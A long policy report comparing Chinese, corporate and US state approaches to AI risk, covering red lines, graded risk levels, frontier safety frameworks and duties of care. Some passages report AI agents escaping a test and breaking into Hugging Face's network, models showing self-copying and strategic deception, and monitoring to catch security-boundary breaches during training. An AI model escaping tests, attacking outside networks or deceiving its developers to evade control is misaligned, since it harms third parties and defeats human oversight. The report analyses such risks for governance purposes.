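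It is also unclear what would follow from the grade. The principle in version 3.0 is to grade the risk and then match measures to it. According to SESEC, version 2.0 attaches no specific duty to any of the five levels, and national and industry standards are expected to supply the detail. TC260 was inviting experts to help write one such standard, on methods for classifying and grading AI applications. According to OhmyNews, the framework is meant to lead to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to changes in what companies do. Until a health regulator writes its part, the chatbot's maker can conclude from a grade of "major" that it should be more careful, but not what it should do.

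None of the five Chinese levels means "prohibited", as the EU's top tier does. The upper four resemble the classes that China's emergency law uses to determine how strongly the authorities respond to accidents and disasters. TC260 probably intended its levels to work similarly, to show how much attention a risk deserves.

### The rules that bind companies

Companies in China do have binding duties, but most come from other texts.

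| Rules | In force since | What they mainly do |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Set duties on content and quality, with security assessment and filing for many public services |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Require visible labels and hidden metadata |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Raises fines and adds an article on AI |
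| Rules on human-like interaction services | July 2026 | Protect users of AI companions |

#### Filing and security assessment

The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They first forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the state. They also require providers to prevent discrimination, avoid endangering people's physical or mental health, and take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. The maker of the medicines chatbot would have to meet these requirements even though its product is far from crossing any red line.

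If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials examine the model before they accept the filing, so the provider needs their consent to launch. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. The EU doesn't require consent before launch, even for the most capable models.

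Providers prepare for the assessment using a technical standard. The current one, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but a provider that ignored it would struggle to persuade officials to accept its filing.

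The standard's predecessor, a technical document that TC260 issued in 2024, shows how such a test works. It listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in demanding fields such as medical information. A provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, then draw at least 1,000 of them at random. The model passed if at least 90% of its answers were acceptable.

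The fifth group would include the double-dose error, so this is one of the few pre-release tests anywhere that might catch it. But if 30 of the 1,000 questions were about missed doses, the chatbot could answer all 30 wrongly and still pass, as long as it made no more than 70 other mistakes. The general duty to improve accuracy continues after launch, but the test only checks whether the chatbot reaches a minimum score.

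The 2024 document also urged providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons. But none of these dangers was named among the 31 risks, so a provider could pass without testing for them.

According to a note to CSET's English translation, the standard's stricter requirements may not be enforceable because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

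The generative AI measures also have a large gap because they do not cover organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. If a company's unreleased model attacked an outsider during a test, the filing duty would not yet apply, so the company could not have breached it. Cybersecurity and criminal law might still apply to the attack.

#### Companions, labels and fines

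The rules on human-like interaction deal with harm that builds up over many conversations. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of chatting, and to have a member of staff take over if a user spoke clearly of suicide. Providers also had to watch for signs of dependence, and carry out a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The Chinese draft covered adults as well as children and required providers to intervene, unlike the monitoring that the Global Call's organisers proposed for child-facing systems.

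The labelling measures are narrower. They help people recognise a synthetic voice or image and help platforms trace where it came from. They would require a label on a scammer's fake video, but they don't address the accuracy of a chatbot's medical advice.

The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking of these texts, but its new article on AI places no specific duty on developers. It commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for security failures with especially serious consequences to 10 million yuan (about €1.2 million). A large AI company could easily afford that fine and has more reason to fear an order to suspend its service.

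#### Agents

Regulators have started to extend binding requirements to loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The policy calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say.

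China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard, but they may depart from a recommended one.

### What regulators have enforced

In April 2025 the CAC launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content, and acted against more than 3,700 accounts. The targets included tools that digitally undress people, clone a voice or face without consent, or operate without the required filing. The second phase focused on rumours, impersonation, fake online engagement and harm to children.

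These figures are much larger than any the EU has reported under the AI Act, and they show that Chinese regulators act against systems well short of any catastrophic red line. They are less informative about safety, because the CAC does not say how many removals prevented an injury or a fraud and how many suppressed political speech. The CAC also chose the targets and decided which totals to publish.

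No Chinese regulator appears to have publicly penalised a developer because a model could design weapons, hack on its own or evade human control. Officials may have dealt with such problems privately during filing, when a company has strong reasons to cooperate and neither side has to publish anything. If so, outsiders cannot check whether they did it well.

### Yellow lines and red lines from Shanghai

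A second Chinese design, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, deals directly with severe risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published it in July 2025 for developers of general-purpose models to adopt voluntarily.

The developer first identifies risks from misuse, loss of control, accidents and effects on society as a whole. It then sets two thresholds for each severe risk. The red line marks an intolerable outcome, and the yellow line is an early-warning threshold. To decide where a model stands, the developer considers the environment in which people will use it, the possible source of the threat, and the capabilities that would make the harm possible. The result places the model in one of three zones:

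- **Green:** the developer may deploy the model routinely, with continuous monitoring.
- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model.
- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory applied the scheme to recent Chinese and Western models and published the results the same month. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were in it for copying themselves or for strategic deception. The researchers could not rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

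These results are more than a year old, and they describe models released before the agent attacks of summer 2026. They still show what the yellow zone meant in practice. The researchers placed most models there for persuasion risk, although companies had already released many of them to the public and nobody had the power to make those companies restrict access.

The Shanghai framework is also narrower than TC260's. Its yellow line is only a guarding measure. A medicines chatbot built on a green-zone model would be monitored continuously. This might reveal the double-dose error, but the zones would not require the chatbot's maker to correct it.

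### Two readings of the Chinese system

China can appear to have a graded system backed by administrative power. The CAC guides the framework, decides which services may launch and can have them removed, so it can make a recommendation a condition of approval without a new law. This happened with TC260's 2024 test, which had no legal force of its own. Providers still prepared for it because officials used it to judge filings. On this view, Western readers underrate the framework because they look for statutes and fines.

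A more sceptical observer would say that China has strong content rules but only unenforced guidance on severe risk. The tests a service must pass before launch grew out of content regulation and name political offences in far more detail than dangerous capabilities. Geopolitechs noted in 2025 that the CAC had become cautious about issuing new binding laws after its generative AI rules, and that academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy. Each version of TC260's guidance has described loss of control more vividly, but the duty to prevent it has barely become more enforceable.

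The sceptical reading fits the evidence on severe risk better. The regulator has enough discretion to act against a dangerous model, but there is no public sign that it has done so, and the published tests would not require a company to look for the danger. The first reading fits ordinary harms better. Chinese providers already have enforceable duties on accuracy and discrimination, and since July they have also had rules on AI companions, while the EU has postponed its main high-risk requirements.

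China's example therefore supports the proponents' reply only in part. It shows that a government can impose duties on systems that cross no red line, but those duties did not come from an agreed list of catastrophic prohibitions, and China still has no binding list of that kind. The mandatory standard on agents could change this if it requires developers to prove before release that people can stop an agent, and gives regulators the means to check.

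## How AI companies' safety frameworks treat models short of their limits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on the severe risks that their most capable models may pose. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses those risks and what it does when a model comes near a limit. The promises are voluntary, although the EU's Code of Practice and some American state laws now require such frameworks.

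### A limit with a condition attached

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the companies' central promise is to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable, and to continue with a model only if they judge that the residual risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguard could keep it there, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

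The words "unless adequately mitigated" make the Seoul prohibition conditional. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks would rule out any system able to carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own. Under the Seoul wording, a company may build and sell such a system if it judges its safeguards good enough. It promises to stop only if it concludes that they cannot work.

This approach is not necessarily lax, because a powerful model that refuses dangerous requests, and whose maker watches for misuse, may do less harm than a weaker model without safeguards. Britain lets chemical plants operate on a similar principle, but its inspectors can overrule an operator's judgement. The Seoul signatories named nobody with that power over them. They said only that trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", should contribute to the thresholds.

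For models below the thresholds, the companies promised to monitor how close each model was to them and to add safeguards as needed to keep it below. Both measures guard against crossing the thresholds. The companies separately affirmed some broader practices, such as helping users recognise AI-generated images and publishing each model's limitations and inappropriate uses. These practices would be useful even without thresholds, so they count as duties below the line, though voluntary ones. The maker of the medicines chatbot might have to disclose that its model makes dosing errors but would not have to correct them.

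### How three frameworks work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

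After OpenAI trains a new model, its staff test the model's capabilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the group decides that the model has High capability in cybersecurity, for example, staff must also report on the planned safeguards and the residual risk. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, which the board can reverse. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

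If the model doesn't reach either level, the group may "recommend no further action". OpenAI used to have low and medium levels too, but removed them because they played no part in its work.

OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The double-dose error would fail at least two of these tests, because it would harm far fewer people and because patients made dosing mistakes before chatbots existed. Dependence on a persuasive chatbot might fail the last test, since the harm builds up slowly and people may recover.

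OpenAI points out that its other safety work covers less severe harms. For example, it moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and now deals with it through usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. The framework's thresholds, reports and committee review do not apply to harms left out of it, but their exclusion doesn't mean that OpenAI permits them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind organise their levels differently. The table compares OpenAI's framework with version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

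| Company | Levels | What a level triggers | Below the first dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Security controls and, for most High risks, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Possibly nothing further |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels (ASL), numbered upwards | At ASL-3, safeguards that make it highly unlikely that realistic attackers can consistently get dangerous help | ASL-2 rules on security and deployment |
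| Google DeepMind | Mostly one Critical Capability Level for each risk | A recommended level of security, a safety case and safeguards that the company "may" choose | Google's other safety practices |

Anthropic's old policy required the most for models below the first dangerous level. Its ASL-2 rules covered suppliers, offices, staff and computer systems, as well as safeguards for users. Google DeepMind has the widest list of severe risks because it also tracks harmful manipulation. But none of the three frameworks requires the company to keep reducing a risk it has judged acceptable.

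This is not unusual. General risk-management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, also call for reducing a risk only until it is acceptable, which is less than ALARP requires.

### What an outside assessment found

Stelling and colleagues carried out their assessment at SaferAI, a research group that campaigns for stricter risk management. The assessment, published in December 2025, covers the 12 companies that had released frameworks after Seoul. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised frameworks but not released them.

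The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the company didn't mention a practice to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. They sorted the criteria into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important within each group. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

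Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

#### The missing risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the greatest risk that a company or society is willing to accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the criteria for the assessment, gives the example of no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation rules are far stricter, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A regulator sets that figure, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should set risk tolerances for AI too.

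Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. xAI defined the harm it wanted to avoid as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defined severe harm but set no limit on its probability. No company defined its tolerance by both severity and probability. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on their tolerance, even though the Seoul signatories had said that trusted actors should help define thresholds.

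The omission allows risk to rise without any company breaking its own rules. Suppose a model without safeguards would give criminals a 20% chance of carrying out a severe attack each year, and safeguards stop 95% of those attacks. The remaining chance is 1%. A year later, a better model would give them a 40% chance. If it falls in the same capability level and has the same safeguards, the remaining chance is 2%. A company that tolerates at most a 1% chance would have to make its safeguards stop 97.5% of attacks, while a company that sets only capability levels could release the model without improving them.

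Real companies cannot calculate such figures with any confidence, which is why they prefer capability levels. But Jackson and colleagues observe that capability tests show whether a model can do something dangerous, not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. A model's level is therefore poor evidence that its risk is acceptable.

#### Risks that nobody has listed

Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Most frameworks cover two to four familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. These findings are the clearest support in the assessment for the critics' claim about attention. Few of these companies have promised to look for risks beyond the severe ones they list, though the list itself may not cause them to neglect other risks.

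#### How far to trust the scores

The researchers judged published promises, so a company with good safety practices and a vague document would score badly. A company could also score well with thresholds that were far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, though the researchers disclosed this. Their ranking also depends on what they chose to measure. They put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

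The assessment may even overrate companies on duties below the line. It uses Campos and colleagues' model of good practice, which is to keep risk under a tolerance at all times, so a company could do very well without promising to reduce risk any further.

A revised edition from 2026 keeps the scores for Anthropic's old policy but notes that the company has replaced it. It also records how companies' promises changed. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous speed-up in AI research once included an example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, but version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates.

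### Marginal risk

Several companies judge a model partly by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other models already create. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model.

A sensible argument for this is that withholding a model that can explain how to attack a power grid protects nobody if anyone can already download an equally capable one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

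Each release, however, becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe AI-enabled attack is 1%, and every company considers it acceptable to increase the existing risk by a tenth. The first release raises the chance to 1.1% and the second to 1.21%. After ten releases it is about 2.6%, although no company has added more than it considered acceptable. No company has decided that 2.6% is tolerable, and one that compares its model only with the latest competitor's never has to consider whether it is.

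OpenAI's version has some protection against this drift. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would prevent a silent race to the bottom, but OpenAI judges the overall risk itself, and the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards.

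Under a marginal-risk clause, a company can justify taking fewer precautions by pointing to poor practice in the rest of its industry, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would not accept as an excuse.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. But it said it might lower those safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues report that in February 2026, version 3 of the policy removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally.

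The old policy gave outsiders no way to prevent the change. Anthropic's board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body the company had set up. Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, more than xAI or Google DeepMind did when they weakened their own policies.

Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the strongest promise made in Seoul. The signatories said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, and they made no exception for a company whose competitors carried on. But they also said their approaches might change and that they would publicly explain any changes. Anthropic met that condition by giving its reasons. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can therefore withdraw from the promise closest to a red line by publicly explaining why.

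Anthropic's decision is strong evidence against relying on companies' own limits. Anthropic had the highest score of the 12, yet within two years of the Seoul summit it gave up the promise that most resembled a prohibition. Legislators could still repeal a statute or postpone it, as the EU did with its high-risk duties, but a company subject to the statute could not make that decision alone.

### OpenAI releases a Critical model

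For Critical models, OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The rule met its first test in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities:

- **7 August:** OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.
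- **18 August:** It reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
- **1 September:** It designated Astra as its first Critical model, in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- **3 September:** It released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable model ever to be broadly deployed.

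OpenAI slowed development considerably but did not halt all of it. In its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said that some of Astra's training and evaluation already met its new security requirements, while many other tasks remained paused. It had isolated risky work from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

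Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when Astra reached the Critical level and when OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, because the halt applied only between those dates. OpenAI did not formally place Astra at that level until 1 September. On 18 August it was still describing a revision of the framework as future work, and admitted that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. A strict reader would have expected the revision first. OpenAI could answer that it had strengthened its protections before the release, and the framework lets OpenAI decide when they are sufficient.

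When OpenAI released Astra, it limited access to the model's most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also warned that the safeguards in the general version might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. By 29 September, Astra also powered "dots", a line of always-on agents that OpenAI (2026) added to Astra's system card, its published account of the model's safety.

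Astra shows what "unless adequately mitigated" means in practice. According to OpenAI, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This is at least close to what the Beijing scientists said no system should be able to do. Under OpenAI's framework, this capability led to more safeguards and a few weeks' delay. The framework has no level above Critical, so a later model much better at hacking would not cross any further cyber threshold.

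The episode is still some evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. The possibility that Astra was Critical contributed to the pause, and OpenAI accepted delays and higher costs. But nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face the month before had given the company a separate reason to act.

### Acting on risk without a new threshold

Some of the precautions OpenAI adopted in response to the Hugging Face attack did not depend on the Critical level. Before the attack, it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its existing model Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected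 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI later shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The 2025 framework required a report on safeguards against misalignment for a High or Critical model that could carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI could stop the release if its Safety Advisory Group found those safeguards inadequate, but the framework didn't specify a level of misbehaviour at which the company had to withhold a model.

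This is the best example here of a company treating a risk as unacceptable without waiting for a model to cross a new capability threshold. It counts against the critics' prediction that companies will treat everything short of a listed limit as permitted. It supports the proponents' reply less strongly, because OpenAI used its own discretion, and another company with the same test results and framework could have released the model with additional safeguards.

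### The White House accord

In September 2026 AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Because the accord is not legally binding, its effect would depend largely on whether outsiders can check what the companies do and publish their findings.

Such checks can be limited under the existing frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit.

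Even a fully independent auditor under the accord would have trouble with the most important question, which is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor could confirm that a company had run its tests, written its reports and obtained the right signatures. But if the company had never stated how much risk it would accept, the auditor would have no figure to judge the remaining risk against. Someone would have to set that figure before the audit could check more than paperwork, and Campos and colleagues are right that a regulator should do it.

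## Whether a general duty of care covers what lists of bans leave out

A general duty of care requires people to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, without listing the acts it forbids. It is the most direct legal answer to the objection that red lines leave out some harmful acts, because a company can breach it by doing something no ban mentions. Since 2024, legislators in Texas, New York, California and Colorado have considered limited versions of this duty for AI companies, but none of the four states has one in its AI law today. Duties of care have lasted better in workplace safety, online safety and liability law, and some of these duties already apply to AI.

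### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A legislature fixes the content of a rule in advance, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires after someone has acted. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Under the standard, a driver learns for certain whether a speed was excessive only when a court decides the case.

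*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of legal rules and standards. A legislature that writes a rule works out once what the law should require, and companies then only have to look it up. Under a standard, each company has to predict what a court would decide. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and standards suit those that are rare or vary a great deal.

If we leave out the cost of trials, a rule is cheaper overall when

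*N* > *W* / (*S* − *L*)

where *N* is the number of companies that face the question, *W* the extra cost of writing the rule, *S* what each company would spend on interpreting the standard, and *L* what it would spend on looking up the rule. Suppose a rule on how chatbots give doses would cost €2 million more to write than a standard. A company would pay €20,000 for legal advice on the standard, or €1,000 to look up the rule. The rule is worth writing once 106 companies need it. If only three companies make such chatbots, it would be a waste of money, but their patients would still need protection.

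The calculation also assumes that the legislature knows about the hazard. It cannot write a rule against a hazard that nobody has noticed, but a standard can cover that hazard as soon as a careful company could have foreseen it. Kaplow separates a law's level of detail from the choice between rules and standards. Adding 20 prohibitions to a list of red lines would make it more detailed, but it would still cover only what its drafters had thought of.

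Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow rules than open standards because rules are easier to learn. This helps the critics of red lines, because a company with both a list of bans and an open duty would probably comply with the list first. The duty would make other harmful conduct unlawful, but the company might not give the duty as much attention as the list.

### The general duty clause

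American workplace law combines specific rules with a general duty. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces many standards, such as those on fall protection. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 also has a general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* gives combustible dust and diacetyl, a food flavouring that can damage the lungs, as examples of hazards for which OSHA had no standard but could still cite employers under the clause.

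The clause protects only employees. If a similar clause protected people who use AI products, a regulator could apply it to the medicines chatbot's double-dose error. The National Law Review lists four things that OSHA must prove, and the table applies them to that error.

| What the regulator must prove | Possible evidence about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| A hazard existed | Records of patients receiving the wrong advice |
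| The company or its industry recognised the hazard | Complaints in the company's files, or published research |
| The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm | The effects of a double dose of the medicines concerned |
| A feasible remedy would have removed or substantially reduced it | A version that copies doses from the approved leaflet |

The second element, that the company recognised the danger, could be hard to prove in a new field. If a company never tests its chatbot, there are fewer records showing that it recognised a danger, so the clause on its own may favour companies that don't test. A separate duty to look for risks, like the one in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, would remove that advantage.

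The remedy must also be specific. In OSHRC's *Americold Logistics*, which concerned a 2023 incident, a judge found that OSHA had not shown that the employer knew, or with reasonable diligence could have known, of the hazardous conditions. Some of OSHA's proposed remedies merely described a desired result, and others were too vague to assess for feasibility. An AI regulator that told a developer only to make its model safer would probably lose for the same reason.

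OSHA doesn't use the clause often. In the 2018 fiscal year it issued around 900 such citations, about 1.5% of nearly 62,000 violations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*. The annual number has varied widely, from 3,816 in 1979 under President Carter to 533 in 1982 under President Reagan. The low share is partly what Kaplow's analysis would predict, because specific standards should already cover the most common hazards. But employers also often contest these citations because the four elements are difficult to define and prove, according to the Laborers' Health and Safety Fund of North America's *A Guide to OSHA's General Duty Clause*.

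The American clause also has a serious limitation as a model for AI. J. J. Keller's *OSHA's General Duty Clause explained* points out that OSHA may not use the clause where a specific standard applies to the hazard, and normally may not use it to demand more than a standard does. Meeting a specific standard can therefore be enough, even if some danger remains. If an AI regulator let chatbots get one in ten medical answers wrong, a clause like OSHA's might not require a company to fix the double-dose error. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act avoids this problem by keeping its general duty in force alongside specific regulations.

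### What four American states did

Texas and Colorado started with a duty on companies to protect people from discrimination by AI systems, while New York and California started with a duty on developers of the most capable models to prevent catastrophes.

| State | Duty in the earlier text | Main requirements of the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Reasonable care against discrimination | Bans that mostly depend on intent |
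| New York | No release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| California | Reasonable care against critical harm | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Colorado | Reasonable care against discrimination | Notices, explanations and human review |

#### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced in December 2024, combined bans with duties. It prohibited practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. It also required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. Small businesses were exempt.

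Suppose a large property company uses software to score prospective tenants and gives that score more weight than anything else. The software marks people down for gaps in employment, so it unlawfully excludes disabled applicants. Under the first bill, the software's maker would have had to take reasonable care to prevent this and give the property company a written report on the system's limitations. The property company would have had to assess the system's impact every year and suspend it if it found that the system broke the rules.

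The enacted version of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, has none of these duties. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. A company whose software rejected many disabled rental applicants would not breach this ban if it never meant to exclude them. Federal housing law might still help the applicants.

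The Texas Legislature weakened the bans as well. The first bill prohibited any system "capable of producing" certain unlawful sexual images. The final law's ban on these systems applies only to someone who develops or distributes one with the "sole intent" of producing such images, and the maker of a general image generator is unlikely to have that sole intent. The EU's ban, by contrast, can apply to a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards.

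The law still presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care. Risk management has become a defence. If a company finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a court may not hold it liable. This gives companies some reason to manage risk, but the law doesn't require them to.

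Capriglione refiled the bill in March 2025. Critics had complained that the first version was too much like the EU AI Act, according to Mondaq's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Cleaned Up Out of the House*. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* attributes the change to technology companies' greater influence after President Trump took office. Capriglione told IAPP, in *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, that he wanted to prevent some of the biggest harms without being "overburdensome". Legislators kept a list of extreme wrongs and dropped the duties around it, which is close to what critics of red lines fear.

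#### New York

Under the original version of New York's RAISE Act, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as by the model helping someone make a biological weapon or committing a serious crime on its own.

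This red line was a standard that fixed the kind of harm but left courts to decide what risk was unreasonable. A developer could therefore have broken the law by creating a danger that was not on any list of capabilities.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and a bill with the amendments followed in January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The final law also lacks the outside audit requirement that, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, was in the bill as introduced.

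From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what developers must describe, including the thresholds they choose for themselves, their safeguards and how they review those safeguards before deployment.

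A developer that published a lax threshold and described it honestly could therefore comply. In *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the original duty to put safeguards in place was "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

#### California

California made the same change over two bills. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harm. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.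 Critics of red lines similarly worry that a list could create false security about whatever it leaves out.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on transparency instead. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum for what developers promise in their frameworks.

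Developers must also report critical safety incidents. According to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident in which an agent escaped a test and broke into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would not qualify on that ground if nobody was hurt. It might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade control.

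#### Colorado

Of the four states, only Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care without an agreement to remove it. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024) required developers of high-risk systems to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. A developer that met the Act's other requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

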